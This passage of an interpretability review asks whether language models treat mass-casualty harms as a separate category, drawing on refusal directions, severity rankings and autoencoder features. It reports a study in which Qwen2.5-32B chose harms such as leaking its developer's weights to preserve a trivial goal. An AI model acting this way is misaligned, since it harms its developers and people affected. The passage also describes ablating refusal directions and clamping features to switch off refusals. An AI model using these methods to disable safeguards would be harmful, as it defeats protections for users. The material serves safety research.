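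The groups differed in OLMo 3 7B, where Maruyama and Pace computed directions for seven kinds of harm, using 1,000 harmful prompts for each kind and harmless prompts from Alpaca. The directions for drugs and weapons, financial crime, non-violent crime and violence formed one cluster, and the direction for privacy violations was furthest from the rest. In Llama-2, the direction for fraud was close to the one for privacy and far from the one for weapons.

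OLMo's developers publish versions of the model saved during training, so Maruyama and Pace could repeat the measurement at 39 points, from the random starting weights to the finished chat model. The cluster was already visible at the start, when the model had learned nothing about crime, so the similarity must come from the prompts' words and sentence forms.

The same shortcut affected detection. The directions from the untrained model separated harmful prompts from harmless ones almost perfectly. When Maruyama and Pace had a language model reword the test prompts, some of the directions' scores fell to between 0.6 and 0.8, though those for violence and privacy stayed near the maximum. The untrained model scored near chance only on prompts that kept the structure of a harmful request and replaced its content.

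Training rearranged the directions, mostly in the first 100,000 steps, and directions from before that point could not reliably steer the finished model's refusals. The final arrangement therefore reflects more than shared vocabulary. Still, anyone who finds similar directions for two kinds of harm should check whether an untrained copy of the model gives the same result, which is possible with few open models.

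The OLMo results also show that the directions for privacy and hate speech moved somewhat closer to the direction for harm in general when the model first learned to follow instructions, after its initial training on text. Maruyama and Pace report no move of drugs and weapons away from the other types, which might be expected if this stage had created a category for the worst requests. However, their category mixes questions about drugs and weapons, so a change confined to weapons of mass destruction could easily go unnoticed.

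### Kinds of refusal and kinds of harm

Joad and colleagues found typical cosines of 0.4 to 0.6 between the directions for 11 kinds of refusal. These values seem to overstate how separate the directions for different harms are, because five of the 11 kinds are not refusals of harmful requests. Four cover requests that are incomplete, have no definite answer, exceed the model's abilities or treat it as a person, and the fifth covers harmless requests that sound dangerous. The remaining six cover harmful content, inappropriate topics and unqualified professional advice. In Gemma-2-9B, the cosines between these six range from 0.51 to 0.92 and average 0.77.

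The directions for hate speech and help with crimes are the closest pair, with a cosine of 0.92. Two directions computed from different samples of the same kind of harm typically had a cosine above 0.95, so even this small gap may be real. The comparison is a little biased toward finding a gap, because the hate speech collection has only 50 prompts and any two samples of 32 share at least 14. The crimes category averages 19 finer types, which would hide any separate direction for the gravest crimes.

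Part of the similarity probably comes from the datasets. Joad and colleagues took their harmless prompts from a collection called WildGuardMix. Only one of the six harm categories came from the same collection, and its direction had an average cosine similarity of 0.65 with the other five, which averaged 0.83 with one another. A difference in style between the collections would produce this pattern, because it would affect those five directions but not the sixth.

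The 11 directions appear to steer the model in nearly the same way partly because of a ceiling effect. At the highest strength, Gemma refused almost everything, whichever direction the researchers added. At a lower strength, it refused 38% of harmless prompts when steered along the direction for incomplete requests and 82% when steered along the one for professional advice. (It already refused half of these prompts without steering.) The directions for hate speech and crime gave 65% and 66%, so these two had nearly the same effect even below the ceiling.

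When Joad and colleagues removed a single direction derived from safety refusals, Gemma stopped refusing several ordinary kinds of harmful request altogether, namely hate speech, help with crimes and inappropriate content. However, 45% of refusals remained for three of the kinds of request that do not involve harm.

Another of their ablation results points the other way, but it is hard to interpret. In Gemma, removing the direction for any one kind of refusal reversed at most 14% of refusals in a test set covering all the kinds, which would fit each direction controlling only its own kind. But removing the direction for the WildGuardMix category reversed 2%, while removing one derived from a specially filtered sample of the same collection reversed 76%, so the choice of prompts can affect the result more than the kind of harm does.

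These directions seem to differ partly in the reason for refusing. Joad and colleagues rewrote the prompts used to compute a direction, keeping the topic but changing the reason for refusal, and then recomputed the direction. In the clearest case, they rewrote harmful requests as ones beyond the model's abilities. Steering with the new direction raised the number of refusals that cited the model's limitations from 6 to 26 out of 50. Three of the other five rewrites had small effects and two had none.

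The sparse autoencoder results fit this account only loosely. For each kind of refusal, Joad and colleagues listed the 1,000 features most associated with refusing, and at layer 20 the 11 lists had 893 features in common. That number probably overstates how much the kinds of refusal share. An autoencoder of this type and size has only about 90 features active at once, so many of the 1,000 may differ very little between refused and accepted prompts. Some shared features also had no fixed meaning. One seemed to detect malware and doxxing requests on prompts about crime, but requests to transcribe an attachment on other prompts.

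Khindkar and Povarova, whose selective ablation separated harmful requests from questions about hidden instructions, found a cosine of only 0.25 between the two directions. When they added the direction for harmful requests while Gemma was responding to questions about its instructions, the model kept refusing but changed its vocabulary. Words and phrases typical of safety refusals rose from 2.6 to 10.4 per 100 tokens, compared with about 1 to 2 for random directions. The reverse intervention had a much weaker effect.

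Khindkar and Povarova compute their harm direction by averaging over ten prompts that range from making sarin, a nerve agent, to picking a high-security lock. A test for a catastrophic category would have to compare these requests with each other instead.

### Different directions with the same effect

In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) give a reason to doubt that a low cosine between two harm directions means the model treats the two harms differently. They started from a random vector, rather than averaging activations, and adjusted it step by step towards three goals: adding the vector should make the model refuse harmless requests, removing it should make the model answer harmful ones, and removing it should leave answers to harmless requests unchanged.

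They then looked for whole regions of such vectors. A refusal cone consists of all the sums

*r* = λ₁*b*₁ + λ₂*b*₂ + … + λₙ*b*ₙ, with every λ at least 0 and not all of them 0

where the *b* vectors are perpendicular to one another and every *r* controls refusal. The search found cones of up to five dimensions in models from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families, although the weakest directions in a cone worked less well as the number of dimensions grew. Two directions with a cosine of 0 can therefore both switch off refusal for the same mixed set of harmful requests. A cosine of 0.35 between weapons and fraud is no proof that the model refuses them by different means.

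Perpendicular directions can also depend on each other. Wollschläger and colleagues found a refusal direction perpendicular to the usual one, which is computed from averages. When they ablated the new direction, the usual one became weaker in later layers, because the layers in between had combined the two. They then used a stricter search for directions that leave each other's strength unchanged under ablation, and still found several. In Gemma-2-2B, ablating more of these directions together made jailbreaks succeed more often, and ablating four or more worked better than ablating the usual direction. This is good evidence that refusal has more than one mechanism.

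The separate directions found by Wollschläger and colleagues are not evidence that refusal mechanisms specialise in kinds of harm. The search did not sort requests by harm type, and it optimised every direction on the same target answers, which they acknowledge as a limitation. *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment* (2025) interprets some of the smaller directions that appeared when Llama 3 8B learned to refuse jailbreaks. These represented features such as role-playing and hypothetical stories, which describe how a user presents a request, not how much harm it could do.

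### Why the results disagree

The studies use different units, but most of their results can be converted to an average cosine. The conversion for the first figure below assumes that the directions are equally long and equally similar to each other. The other figures are averages of the reported cosines.

| Directions compared | Harmless prompts | Average cosine |
|---|---|---|
| 55 harm types, Llama-3.1-8B | One set of 10 for all types | About 0.95 or more |
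| 6 kinds of refusal involving harm, inappropriate topics or advice, Gemma-2-9B | One pool for all kinds | 0.77 |
| All 11 kinds of refusal, Gemma-2-9B | One pool for nearly all kinds | 0.55 |
| 5 harm domains, Llama-2-7B | Separate sets of 20 | 0.50 |
| Harmful requests and questions about instructions, Gemma-2-9B | One set of 10 for both | 0.25 |

The choice of categories explains part of the spread. The two middle rows for Gemma use the same directions, but adding refusals that have little to do with harm lowers the average from 0.77 to 0.55. The last row compares two requests that have even less in common. These lower figures are not evidence that models separate kinds of harm, because the requests being compared differ in more than the kind of harm.

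The harmless prompts explain some of the rest. Using a separate set for each kind of harm avoids the increase in cosines that a shared set causes, but noise from small samples then lowers them. If two independent estimates of the same Llama-2 direction had a cosine of 0.8, the measured 0.35 between weapons and fraud would correspond to a true value of about 0.44. Nobody has reported the cosine between two such estimates for Llama-2, so its directions may be more similar than the measured values suggest.

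The method used to extract a direction also has a large effect. Khindkar and Povarova computed the direction from harmless to harmful requests in two ways, once from a linear classifier and once from the difference in averages. The cosine between the two results was 0.68, even though both used the same prompts, layer and token. This is only slightly higher than the 0.63 between weapons and cybercrime. Shah and colleagues' method differs further from that of the other studies, because their probes come from attention outputs, while the other studies compared averages in the residual stream.

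Token position may matter most when looking for a separate representation of catastrophic requests. Zhao and colleagues report that harmfulness directions, read at the end of the user's instruction, may vary from one risk category to another, while refusal directions, read at the end of the whole input, are more consistent. Joad and colleagues and Khindkar and Povarova both read activations at the later position, just before the model's reply. Most of the careful comparisons therefore come from the position where kinds of harm are likely to differ least. A model could represent a pathogen request as a separate kind of request at the end of the instruction, and a refusal direction computed a few tokens later might contain hardly any trace of that distinction.

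## Whether models rank harms on one severity scale

To test whether a model ranks harms by severity, researchers can have it choose between two harms many times. This is more direct than measuring the angles between harm directions, which do not show whether the model has such a ranking. If the choices fit a single severity scale, they support the graded account, though a model with a separate category for catastrophe could make the same choices.

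### Twenty-two harms in one order

The strongest evidence for a single scale comes from *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals*, in which Jaipersaud and Creager tested Qwen2.5-32B, an open model from Alibaba. They wrote short descriptions of 22 harms. Eighteen were things an AI agent might do, with a mild, a medium and a serious version in each of six categories: leaking information, deception, impersonation, sabotage, coercion and withholding help. Coercion, for example, ranged from threatening to reveal an embarrassing mistake to threatening to release records that would destroy a career. The other four were reference outcomes: a ten-minute wait for an online service, the loss of a month's income, a life-threatening injury, and the deaths of one hundred people.

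The model had to answer with a single letter which of two harms was worse, for all 231 pairs. Jaipersaud and Creager read the probability of each letter from the model's output and averaged it over five wordings and both orders of the options. They then fitted a Bradley–Terry model, which turns paired comparisons into a ranking by giving each harm *j* one number, *v*ⱼ:

P(*j* judged worse than *k*) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*v*ⱼ − *v*ₖ))

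Only the difference between the two numbers matters. If the difference is 0, the model should pick each harm half the time, and if it is 2, the model should pick the worse one 88% of the time.

The fitted order agreed with the model's preferred answer for 98% of the pairs, or all but about five. It also predicted 96% of comparisons that were not used in the fit. The method does not guarantee this agreement. The model could have rated blackmail worse than sabotage, sabotage worse than deception, and deception worse than blackmail, and no single order can fit all three answers. The order also makes sense, with short delays at the bottom and mass death and leaving a person to die at the top.

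### From a ranking to a decision

Jaipersaud and Creager also checked whether the scale predicts decisions. They gave the model a goal, such as avoiding ten minutes offline, and told it that only one of the 18 harmful actions would preserve the goal. The model then chose between acting and refusing. With 14 goals, this made 252 conflicts. If *D* is the model's log-odds of choosing the harm, their main formula is

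*D* ≈ α + β₁·(importance of the goal) − β₂·(severity of the harm)

The importance of each goal came from a separate round of comparisons. Neither those comparisons nor the ones between harms paired a goal with a harm. The table gives the share of the variation in *D* that each formula explained in conflicts not used to fit it.

| Predictors | Share explained |
|---|---|
| Importance of the goal | 0.234 |
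| Severity of the harm | 0.302 |
| Both | 0.558 |
| Both, plus an offset for each harm category | 0.590 |
| Both, plus an interaction between them | 0.592 |
| A separate effect for every goal and every harm | 0.810 |

The result for both predictors hardly changes, at 0.557, when the fit leaves out every conflict involving a given harm. A harm's place on the scale therefore helps predict decisions about that harm even when none of its conflicts were used to fit the formula.

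An offset lets the model treat a whole category of harm, such as coercion, as worse than its severity alone would predict. Jaipersaud and Creager took the idea from research on protected values, which some people refuse to trade away whatever they are offered. The offsets added only 0.032, so Jaipersaud and Creager conclude that the model does not protect whole categories of harm.

That small gain still leaves room for one exception. Suppose the model treated five categories purely by severity and added a penalty δ to the sixth, unrelated to its severity. The penalty would apply to one sixth of the conflicts, so it would explain

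(1/6)·(5/6)·δ² ≈ 0.139·δ²

of the variation, with δ in standard deviations of *D*. Setting this equal to 0.032 gives a δ of about 0.48. A shift of nearly half a standard deviation for a single category is not trivial, and it fits the reported figures.

The rise to 0.810 is harder to explain by severity alone. Giving every goal and harm its own effect lets the formula explain another quarter of the variation, so some goals and harms influence the model more or less than their place on the scale predicts. These exceptions mostly don't follow the six categories, but they could follow something else about the acts, such as whether they are illegal.

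### Why one order does not rule out a category

Suppose a model judges each harm by its severity *s* and adds a bonus *K* for any harm in a catastrophic category, so that *c* is 1 for those harms and 0 for the rest:

*v*ⱼ = *s*ⱼ + *K*·*c*ⱼ

The Bradley–Terry formula fits this model perfectly because it needs only one number per harm, regardless of how the model produces that number. A separate category would appear as a high position on the scale. A threshold near the top might not appear at all, because it changes what the model does without changing how it ranks harms.

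A large bonus might leave a visible gap in the scale, but these 22 harms could hardly have revealed one. None involves a weapon, and only one, a hundred deaths with no stated cause, would count as catastrophic under a threshold of 50 victims. The next most serious is cancelling an emergency dispatch and leaving one person to die, so even a smooth scale could have a gap between one death and a hundred. Jaipersaud and Creager plot the fitted values but don't list them or test for a gap.

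Distances near the top of such a scale are also sensitive to changes in probability too small to notice in the model's answers. If the model picks the hundred deaths with 99.9% probability, the fitted difference is 6.9, and at 99.9999% it is 13.8. The 252 conflicts also did not include the hundred deaths, so there are no data on how the model decides when the harmful act itself would kill many people.

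Forced choices tend to produce an order whatever the items are. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), Zhou and Ackerman used the same kind of question to have seven models rank religions, animals, countries and policies. The fitted rankings predicted 94% of new choices on average and never less than 89%. But the rankings did not act as incentives when the models worked on realistic writing tasks, so an orderly ranking may have little effect on what a model does when it isn't making comparisons.

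The format of a question can greatly change the model's answer. In one of Jaipersaud and Creager's conflicts, the model can avoid ten minutes offline by sending its developer's model weights to an outsider. The probability of the harmful answer was 0.84 in the bare question but fell below 0.001 when a fictional scenario surrounded the same choice. When the model described its next step in its own words, it chose the harm in all ten responses. Across 94 conflicts, adding the scenario only partly preserved the order (rank correlation 0.69). The comparisons between harms were much steadier, since leaving out any one wording barely changed the ranking, but they all used the bare format.

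On a single severity scale, the distance between harms matters as well as their order. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) had models rate how good or bad it would feel to win or lose between £0.20 and £12. In all nine chat models, the ratings grew roughly as the amount raised to a power between 0.01 and 0.37. A loss a hundred times larger would get a rating 5.5 times as strong at the highest power, but only 5% stronger at the lowest. If models rate deaths the way they rate money, some may always rank a million deaths as worse than a hundred but rate them as only slightly worse.

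A curve of this kind could also make a smooth rise in severity look like a jump. If severity equals the number of victims raised to the power 0.37, it increases by 1.34 from 1 victim to 10 and by 10.54 from 10 to 1,000. If severity rose with the logarithm of the number of victims instead, the second increase would be twice the first, or 2.69. Someone who assumed a logarithmic scale could mistake the extra 7.85 for evidence of a separate category for catastrophes, although the formula contains no such category.

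### Scales of value in activations

A model's ranking of harms in its answers could come from a matching scale in its activations, or the model could compute each comparison when asked. Most research on this question concerns value in general rather than harm. *Representation Engineering* (2023) reported that a single component dominates the activations for scenarios of high and low utility (how desirable an outcome is). This is not very surprising, because the scenarios came from a dataset built around that contrast. *Utility Engineering* (2025) fitted a utility to each outcome from a model's pairwise choices, much as a Bradley–Terry model does, and then trained linear probes to predict those utilities from activations. The probes' predictions were closer to the fitted utilities in larger models.

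Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, tested such a scale more thoroughly. They had Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B choose which of two tasks to carry out, fitted a utility to each task, and trained a probe on activations at the end of the user's turn to predict these utilities. On new tasks, the probe's predictions correlated with the utilities at 0.87 in Gemma and 0.94 in Qwen. On tasks from a topic missing from the training data, the correlations were still 0.83 and 0.87. A probe trained on a separate text-embedding model did worse, so a task's subject does not fully explain the result.

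The direction also affects Gemma's choices. When the group added it to the tokens of one task and subtracted it from those of the other, the model chose the first task about 99% of the time. With the signs reversed, it chose that task about 1% of the time. A random direction of the same size had no effect. The group found no comparable effect in Qwen.

Harmful tasks scored lower than harmless ones on the same topic, by 4.52 on average, but they scored higher, by 1.15, when a prompt told Gemma to play an evil character. How many people a task could hurt does not depend on the character the model is playing, so Gilg and colleagues found a signal for what the model prefers rather than a severity scale, though severity may be one input to it. They compared harmful tasks with harmless ones, which leaves open whether the score falls steadily as harms get worse. They also do not claim that the direction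 is unique, since several perpendicular probes tracked preferences on tasks like those in the training data.

Language models seem to represent moral content on more than one scale. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) found separate directions for the different kinds of moral concern that psychologists distinguish, "rather than a single harm-based continuum". These directions appear during the initial training on text, and later training adjusts them. The finding is evidence against the idea that models reduce every wrong to an amount of harm, but they could still rank harms, including the scam and the pathogen, on a single severity scale.

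### Severity labels that stop at "high"

A severity probe needs examples with graded labels, and the common labelling schemes leave out catastrophic harms. In *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk* (Hu, Wei and Atluri, 2026), annotators at Microsoft labelled 1,250 prompts and the replies to them as safe, low, medium or high in four categories: sexual content, hate, violence and self-harm. The scheme has no category for weapons and no level above high. A probe trained on these labels could learn to tell an insult from a serious threat, but its training data would include no requests that could lead to thousands of deaths.

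Hu and colleagues found that the two OpenAI models they tested gave a harmful reply to 24.9% of harmful sexual prompts, compared with 7.3% of hateful ones. This is a mild reason to doubt that replies depend on a single severity scale. However, the researchers did not match the categories for severity in this comparison, so the sexual prompts may have been milder.

OpenAI's scheme in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* combines severity and likelihood in one grade, and its top grade is also "high". A probable moderate injury and a possible pandemic can therefore receive the same grade.

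Other schemes include weapons but don't grade severity. Llama Guard 3, a model that Meta released for filtering harmful prompts and replies, has 14 categories, which list "Indiscriminate Weapons" alongside defamation and election interference without ranking them. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) used these categories to sort 200 harmful prompts, ten of which concerned such weapons. A researcher could train a severity probe on Microsoft's graded violence prompts and test whether it scores prompts in Llama Guard's weapons category above everything in the training data, but nobody appears to have published such a test.

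Most harm probes do not grade severity. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) trained small classifiers on the final layer of Llama-3.1-8B to label text as harmful or not. Their F1 scores, which account for both missed cases and false alarms, ranged from 83% to 99% on three benchmarks. The paper notes that real systems may need finer harm scores.

*Calling the Bluff* (2026) trained a probe on graded severity, with five levels from L0 to L4. A linear classifier on a frozen text encoder, a model that turns text into vectors without writing replies, reached an accuracy of about 0.915 and did better than the paper's own more elaborate system. The paper's explanation is that severity in these chats corresponds to the intensity and emotional charge of the language, which encoders already pick up from ordinary text. Emotional charge is a poor guide to the severity of catastrophic requests. A probe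 that had learned it could rank a furious threat to slash someone's tyres above a calm, technical question about how a pathogen spreads between people.

### Grammar that looks like severity

Sentence form can also produce a false severity ranking, which could be mistaken for a ranking of danger that every model learns from text. One experiment covered nine models, from DistilGPT-2, with 82 million parameters, to Llama-3.1-8B. For each model, the experimenter computed a direction from the difference between phrases that open a refusal, such as "I can't", and phrases that open a helpful reply, such as "Of course", then placed 100 harmful requests from a public benchmark along it. The models agreed closely on the order, including models that had received no training to refuse.

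To find out what the ranking measured, the experimenter crossed harm with grammar in 20 sets of four sentences. One set had a command to write a tutorial on making a bomb, the same command about a candle, a statement about bombs and a matching statement about candles. For each factor, the experiment reports a partial eta squared, which is

variation due to the factor / (variation due to the factor + unexplained variation)

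This measure averaged 0.638 for grammar and 0.083 for harm. These figures understate the gap because each factor's own variation is also in the denominator. Dividing by the unexplained variation alone gives about 1.76 and 0.09, a ratio of nearly 20 to 1, although averaging over nine models makes this rough. The harmless version scored higher than the harmful one in 77% of the sets. For example, in Llama, making vanilla extract scored higher than making sarin.

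The direction seems to reflect how closely a prompt resembles an ordinary instruction. In the benchmark, requests about physical harm often begin with words like "Write a tutorial", while milder ones ask the model to draft an email or argue for a position. The more dangerous requests could therefore rank higher because of their wording.

Other refusal directions may not track grammar. The direction in this experiment came from the opening words of replies, averaged over tokens. Arditi and colleagues compared harmful with harmless instructions at a single token, and since most prompts on both sides are commands, grammar is less likely to distinguish them. The reply-based experiment also reports no steering or ablation along its direction, whereas *Which Words a Model Fears* (2026) steered along refusal directions in eight models. Adding the direction to harmless text caused refusals, adding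 it at half strength had a smaller effect, and random directions of the same size changed the refusal rate by at most 0.02. In a closer test on one small Qwen model, subtracting half the difference between harm-worded and neutral-worded text lowered refusal of the harm-worded text by 0.08, and adding it to the neutral text raised refusal by about as much.

A second result from the grammar experiment appears more damaging but is probably flawed. The experimenter built another direction from 20 pairs of commands that differed only in harm, such as the bomb and the candle. Even along this direction, grammar had a partial eta squared of 0.613 and harm only 0.006. The direction was the first principal component of the 20 differences, and principal component analysis normally begins by subtracting the average difference, which is what the harmful versions have in common. If the experimenter used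 the standard method, the analysis removed the shared harm signal and kept the variation among pairs, such as how a bomb differs from ransomware. Using the average difference as the direction would be a fairer test.

### A signal that rises with the dose

The most convincing sign of a graded danger signal inside a model comes from research on emotions. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write short stories about characters experiencing each of 171 emotions. For each emotion, they computed a direction by averaging the model's activations over that emotion's stories and subtracting the average over all emotions. They also removed components that were prominent in emotionally neutral text.

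They then gave the model a message from a user who had taken Tylenol for back pain, changing only the number of milligrams. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a shorter account of the same research, reports that activation along the "afraid" direction rose and activation along the "calm" direction fell as the dose became life-threatening. The subject, the grammar and nearly all the words stayed the same, so the model must have combined the number with information it had learned about the drug.

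The dose result holds up better than some of the other evidence for emotion directions. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) showed that averages of fixed word vectors, which ignore context, can also identify the emotion in a story, including on new topics, so much of the directions' ability to do this could come from vocabulary. However, averaged word vectors cannot test the dose result, and the paper lists it among the most likely places to find evidence about the model itself.

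The Tylenol message differs from a catastrophic request because it endangers only the user, who is asking for help, not a weapon. Sofroniew and colleagues read the activations just before the reply, so the "afraid" direction may partly reflect the worried tone of the answer the model is about to give. Its rise with the dose also fits either a scale with no threshold or one with a threshold at the lethal dose. To tell these apart, a researcher would need to test closely spaced doses around the lethal one, and to vary a second danger, such as the number of people exposed to a gas, to check whether the same direction responds.

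## Features for weapons of mass destruction

To find the directions for harm, refusal and fear described so far, researchers chose each concept in advance. That method finds a signal for mass-casualty weapons only if someone looks for one. A sparse autoencoder learns a large set of directions from ordinary text without being given any concepts, and researchers then examine what each direction responds to. If a model has a category for catastrophe, it might appear in this set.

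### Splitting an activation into features

The best-known search of this kind is by Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*. They trained sparse autoencoders on Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized model. An autoencoder is a network that learns to reproduce its own input. Theirs takes an activation *x* from the residual stream halfway through the model and rebuilds it as a sum:

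*x̂* = *b* + *f*₁·*d*₁ + *f*₂·*d*₂ + … + *f*ₙ·*d*ₙ

The directions *d* are the same for every input. The numbers *f* change with the input and give the strength of each direction in that activation. Researchers call each direction, with its number, a feature. The autoencoder computes the numbers as

*f*ᵢ = max(0, *e*ᵢ·*x* + *a*ᵢ)

where *e*ᵢ and *a*ᵢ are learned, so a feature stays at zero unless the activation points far enough along *e*ᵢ. Training minimises the average of

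‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ·(*f*₁‖*d*₁‖ + *f*₂‖*d*₂‖ + … + *f*ₙ‖*d*ₙ‖)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalizes active features, which pushes the autoencoder to reconstruct each activation from as few features as possible. The largest autoencoder had about 34 million features, of which fewer than 300 were active on an average token. About 65% of the features were never active in a sample of ten million tokens.

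Researchers interpret a feature by reading the texts that activate it most strongly. They test its effect by clamping it, which means setting its activation to a chosen value while the model runs. When Templeton and colleagues clamped a feature for scam emails to a high value, Claude wrote a scam email, which it would normally refuse to do.

### Fourteen features in one group

An appendix to *Scaling Monosemanticity* lists 14 features under the heading "Weapons of mass destruction, and catastrophic risks". By their short descriptions, they divide like this:

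| Subject | Features | Descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Biology | 8 | Biological weapons, viruses modified to spread more easily or do more damage, smallpox, accidental release of dangerous agents |
| Biology and chemistry | 1 | Terrorist groups' use of biological and chemical weapons |
| Chemistry | 2 | Nerve agents and other chemical weapons, toxic substances in general |
| Nuclear technology | 1 | Uranium enrichment and other steps in building a nuclear weapon |
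| No single subject | 2 | Fast-spreading disasters, and scenarios of catastrophic or existential risk |

The researchers grouped these features themselves, so the grouping is not evidence that the model has such a category. They looked for features relevant to safety, had Claude write most of the descriptions, and sorted the results under headings. The sorting is loose; for example, a feature for harm and abuse, including credit card theft, is under "Power-seeking behavior".

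None of the 14 features covers the whole group. The existential-risk feature has the closest label, but a feature for scenarios could respond to an essay about asteroids and not to a request for a nerve agent. A better candidate, listed under "Dangerous or criminal behavior", is described as terrorists, rogue groups or states acquiring nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. That description includes all three weapon types and leaves out scams, which is how the shared signal *v* should behave under the category account.

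That feature may still represent only a topic. News reports and policy papers often name the three weapon types together, so a model could easily learn a feature for weapons proliferation whether or not it treats such weapons as a special kind of harm. One could test this with a request that mentions no weapon, terrorist or state but asks how to make a virus more contagious. Such a request should activate a feature for catastrophic requests but not one for proliferation.

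The same doubt applies to the biological weapons feature that Templeton and colleagues highlight. They call it "Developing biological weapons" in the main text, but the appendix describes it as discussion of the threat of biological weapons. The texts that activate it read like public information about bioterrorism. Templeton and colleagues trained the autoencoders on web pages and other public text, not on the user-assistant conversations that Anthropic uses in later training. The features therefore show what Claude represents when it reads about weapons, and they could miss a signal specific to requests.

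Of the eight biology features, one came from the smallest autoencoder, which has about a million features, and seven came from the largest. Larger autoencoders can divide a topic more finely, and Templeton and colleagues found that rarer concepts need larger autoencoders to get a feature at all. The number of biology features therefore doesn't mean that biology is especially important to the model.

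The lack of a feature for the whole group is only weak evidence that the model has no such category. Templeton and colleagues think they may be orders of magnitude short of finding every feature in Sonnet. The penalty on active features can also hide a signal that exists. Suppose the activation for a bioweapon request includes *p* + *v*, where *p* stands for pathogens and *v* for catastrophe, and both have length one and are perpendicular. The autoencoder could represent it in two ways:

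- with separate features for *p* and *v*, at a penalty of λ·(1 + 1) = 2λ
- with one merged feature pointing along *p* + *v*, at a penalty of λ·√2 ≈ 1.41λ

The merged feature has a lower sparsity penalty. A nuclear request, *n* + *v*, would get its own merged feature for the same reason. A researcher reading the results would find one feature for biological weapons and another for nuclear weapons, but none for catastrophe, even though both features include *v*.

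Merging would be detectable because the two merged features would have a cosine of 0.5 even if *p* and *n* were perpendicular. A signal for harm in general would also raise the cosine, so the test needs a comparison with other crimes. If the model has a separate category, features for biological and nuclear weapons should be closer to each other than either is to features for crimes such as murder or bomb-making. Someone with access to the directions could check this without running the model.

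*Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) lists features from a smaller open model, Llama-3.2-3B, that also have labels for subjects and types of offence, such as illicit finance, defamation and violent scenes. None of these labels describes a level of severity.

### From a weapon to a refusal

A list of features doesn't show how a model uses them, so Anthropic's researchers studied this in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller model, using a transcoder. A transcoder is similar to a sparse autoencoder, but it predicts what the model's MLP layers will add to the residual stream, which lets researchers estimate how much one feature contributes to later ones. They draw the result for a single prompt as an attribution graph, which links the prompt's words to features and those features to the next word of the reply.

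*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, includes a graph of how Claude processes a plain question about how to make a bomb. Claude's refusals usually begin with "I", so the researchers worked backwards from that word. The word "bomb" activates features for bombs and weapons. Together with the word "make", these activate features for making a bomb, which activate features for dangerous weapon requests. Those activate a cluster of features for harmful requests and refusals, which makes "I" more likely as the first word of the response.

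Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (April 2025), a set of informal notes, describes a shorter route for another bomb prompt. The bomb and weapon features fed directly into the general harmful-request features, and the graph showed no features for making a bomb. Much of the input to the harmful-request features came from parts of the computation that the transcoder did not capture, so the graph shows only part of what caused the refusal.

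These features can activate even when a prompt doesn't name a weapon. Claude will write an advertisement for cleaning with bleach or with ammonia, but refuses to write one for cleaning with both, because the mixture gives off a toxic gas, which the prompt doesn't mention.

The researchers also looked for the same structure across prompts, starting from a general harmful-request feature and using the transcoder's weights to find which features usually feed it. Many of these represented particular harms, such as software backdoors, and responded to ordinary text as well as conversations. The general features responded mostly when a user asked an assistant for something harmful. Dictionaries trained only on pretraining text contained very few refusal features. The researchers suggest that a model learns about separate kinds of harm from text, and that later training connects them to a shared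 signal for harmful requests.

This arrangement resembles the subject-based account and fits the shared and specific refusal features that Joad and colleagues found. But several dozen features regularly influenced Haiku's refusals across the researchers' graphs for 200 prompts from a general collection of harmful requests. These features fell weakly into several groups by meaning.

If the model has a separate category for catastrophic harm, it could lie between the specific features and the general ones. The features for dangerous weapon requests are in that position, since they take input from features for a particular weapon and feed the general signal. To represent catastrophic harm, they would have to respond to pathogens and nuclear devices but not to a switchblade. The bomb prompt can't show whether they do, because it doesn't specify the scale of the attack, which could target a mailbox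 or a stadium.

The April notes contain one small comparison between a conventional weapon and a weapon of mass destruction. Anthropic's researchers tried short prompts on one of the harmful-request features and reported its activation as a percentage of the highest value in their published examples:

| Prompt | Activation |
|---|---|
| How do I make a bomb? | 78.8% |
| What's in The Anarchist Cookbook? | 78.2% |
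| How to make a bomb | 68.2% |
| How do you make a chemical weapon? | 67.6% |

The chemical weapon scores slightly lower than the bomb, and lower than a question about what is in a well-known book of bomb and drug recipes, which suggests that this feature does not measure severity. The two bomb prompts differ by 10.6 points, so phrasing matters more here than the choice of weapon. This is only one feature, and the researchers examined it because its published examples had made it look specific to bombs. Still, a request for a chemical weapon does not activate this part of the refusal path more strongly, so any special treatment would have to come from other features.

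### Classifiers for bioweapon prompts

If features separate dangerous biology from ordinary biology, a simple classifier should be able to use them. In 2024, Bricken, Marcus and colleagues trained classifiers to tell harmful prompts about bioweapons from harmless ones (*Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*). They compared classifiers trained on sparse autoencoder features with classifiers trained on raw activations, in an 18-layer research model and in Claude 3 Sonnet.

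The feature classifier and the raw-activation classifier performed about equally well on most of the test data. On prompts translated into other languages or written in computer encodings, the feature classifier did better, with an AUROC of 0.96 against 0.90. It also correctly labelled a question about recovering from pneumonia as harmless in both normal spelling and text-message shorthand, while the raw-activation classifier's label changed between the two. On a dataset called "human", raw activations from Sonnet worked slightly better.

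The most readable result is a small decision tree, which classifies a prompt by asking whether one feature is active and then, depending on the answer, whether another is. It used three features:

- mentions of contagious or dangerous pathogens
- how to turn something into an aerosol, a mist of particles that can hang in the air
- how to keep a pathogen viable, meaning alive and able to infect

None of these features represents danger, since vaccine researchers also keep pathogens viable and makers of asthma inhalers also produce aerosols. The tree detects a bioweapon prompt from a combination of subject and technique, and at least two of its three features would be useless for a nuclear prompt. Decision-tree training normally starts with the feature that best separates the examples, so if the autoencoder had a clean feature for mass-casualty requests, the tree would probably have used it.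 The absence of such a feature from the tree is mild evidence that the autoencoder doesn't have one, but the tree was trained on synthetic prompts, in which a narrower feature might have worked just as well.

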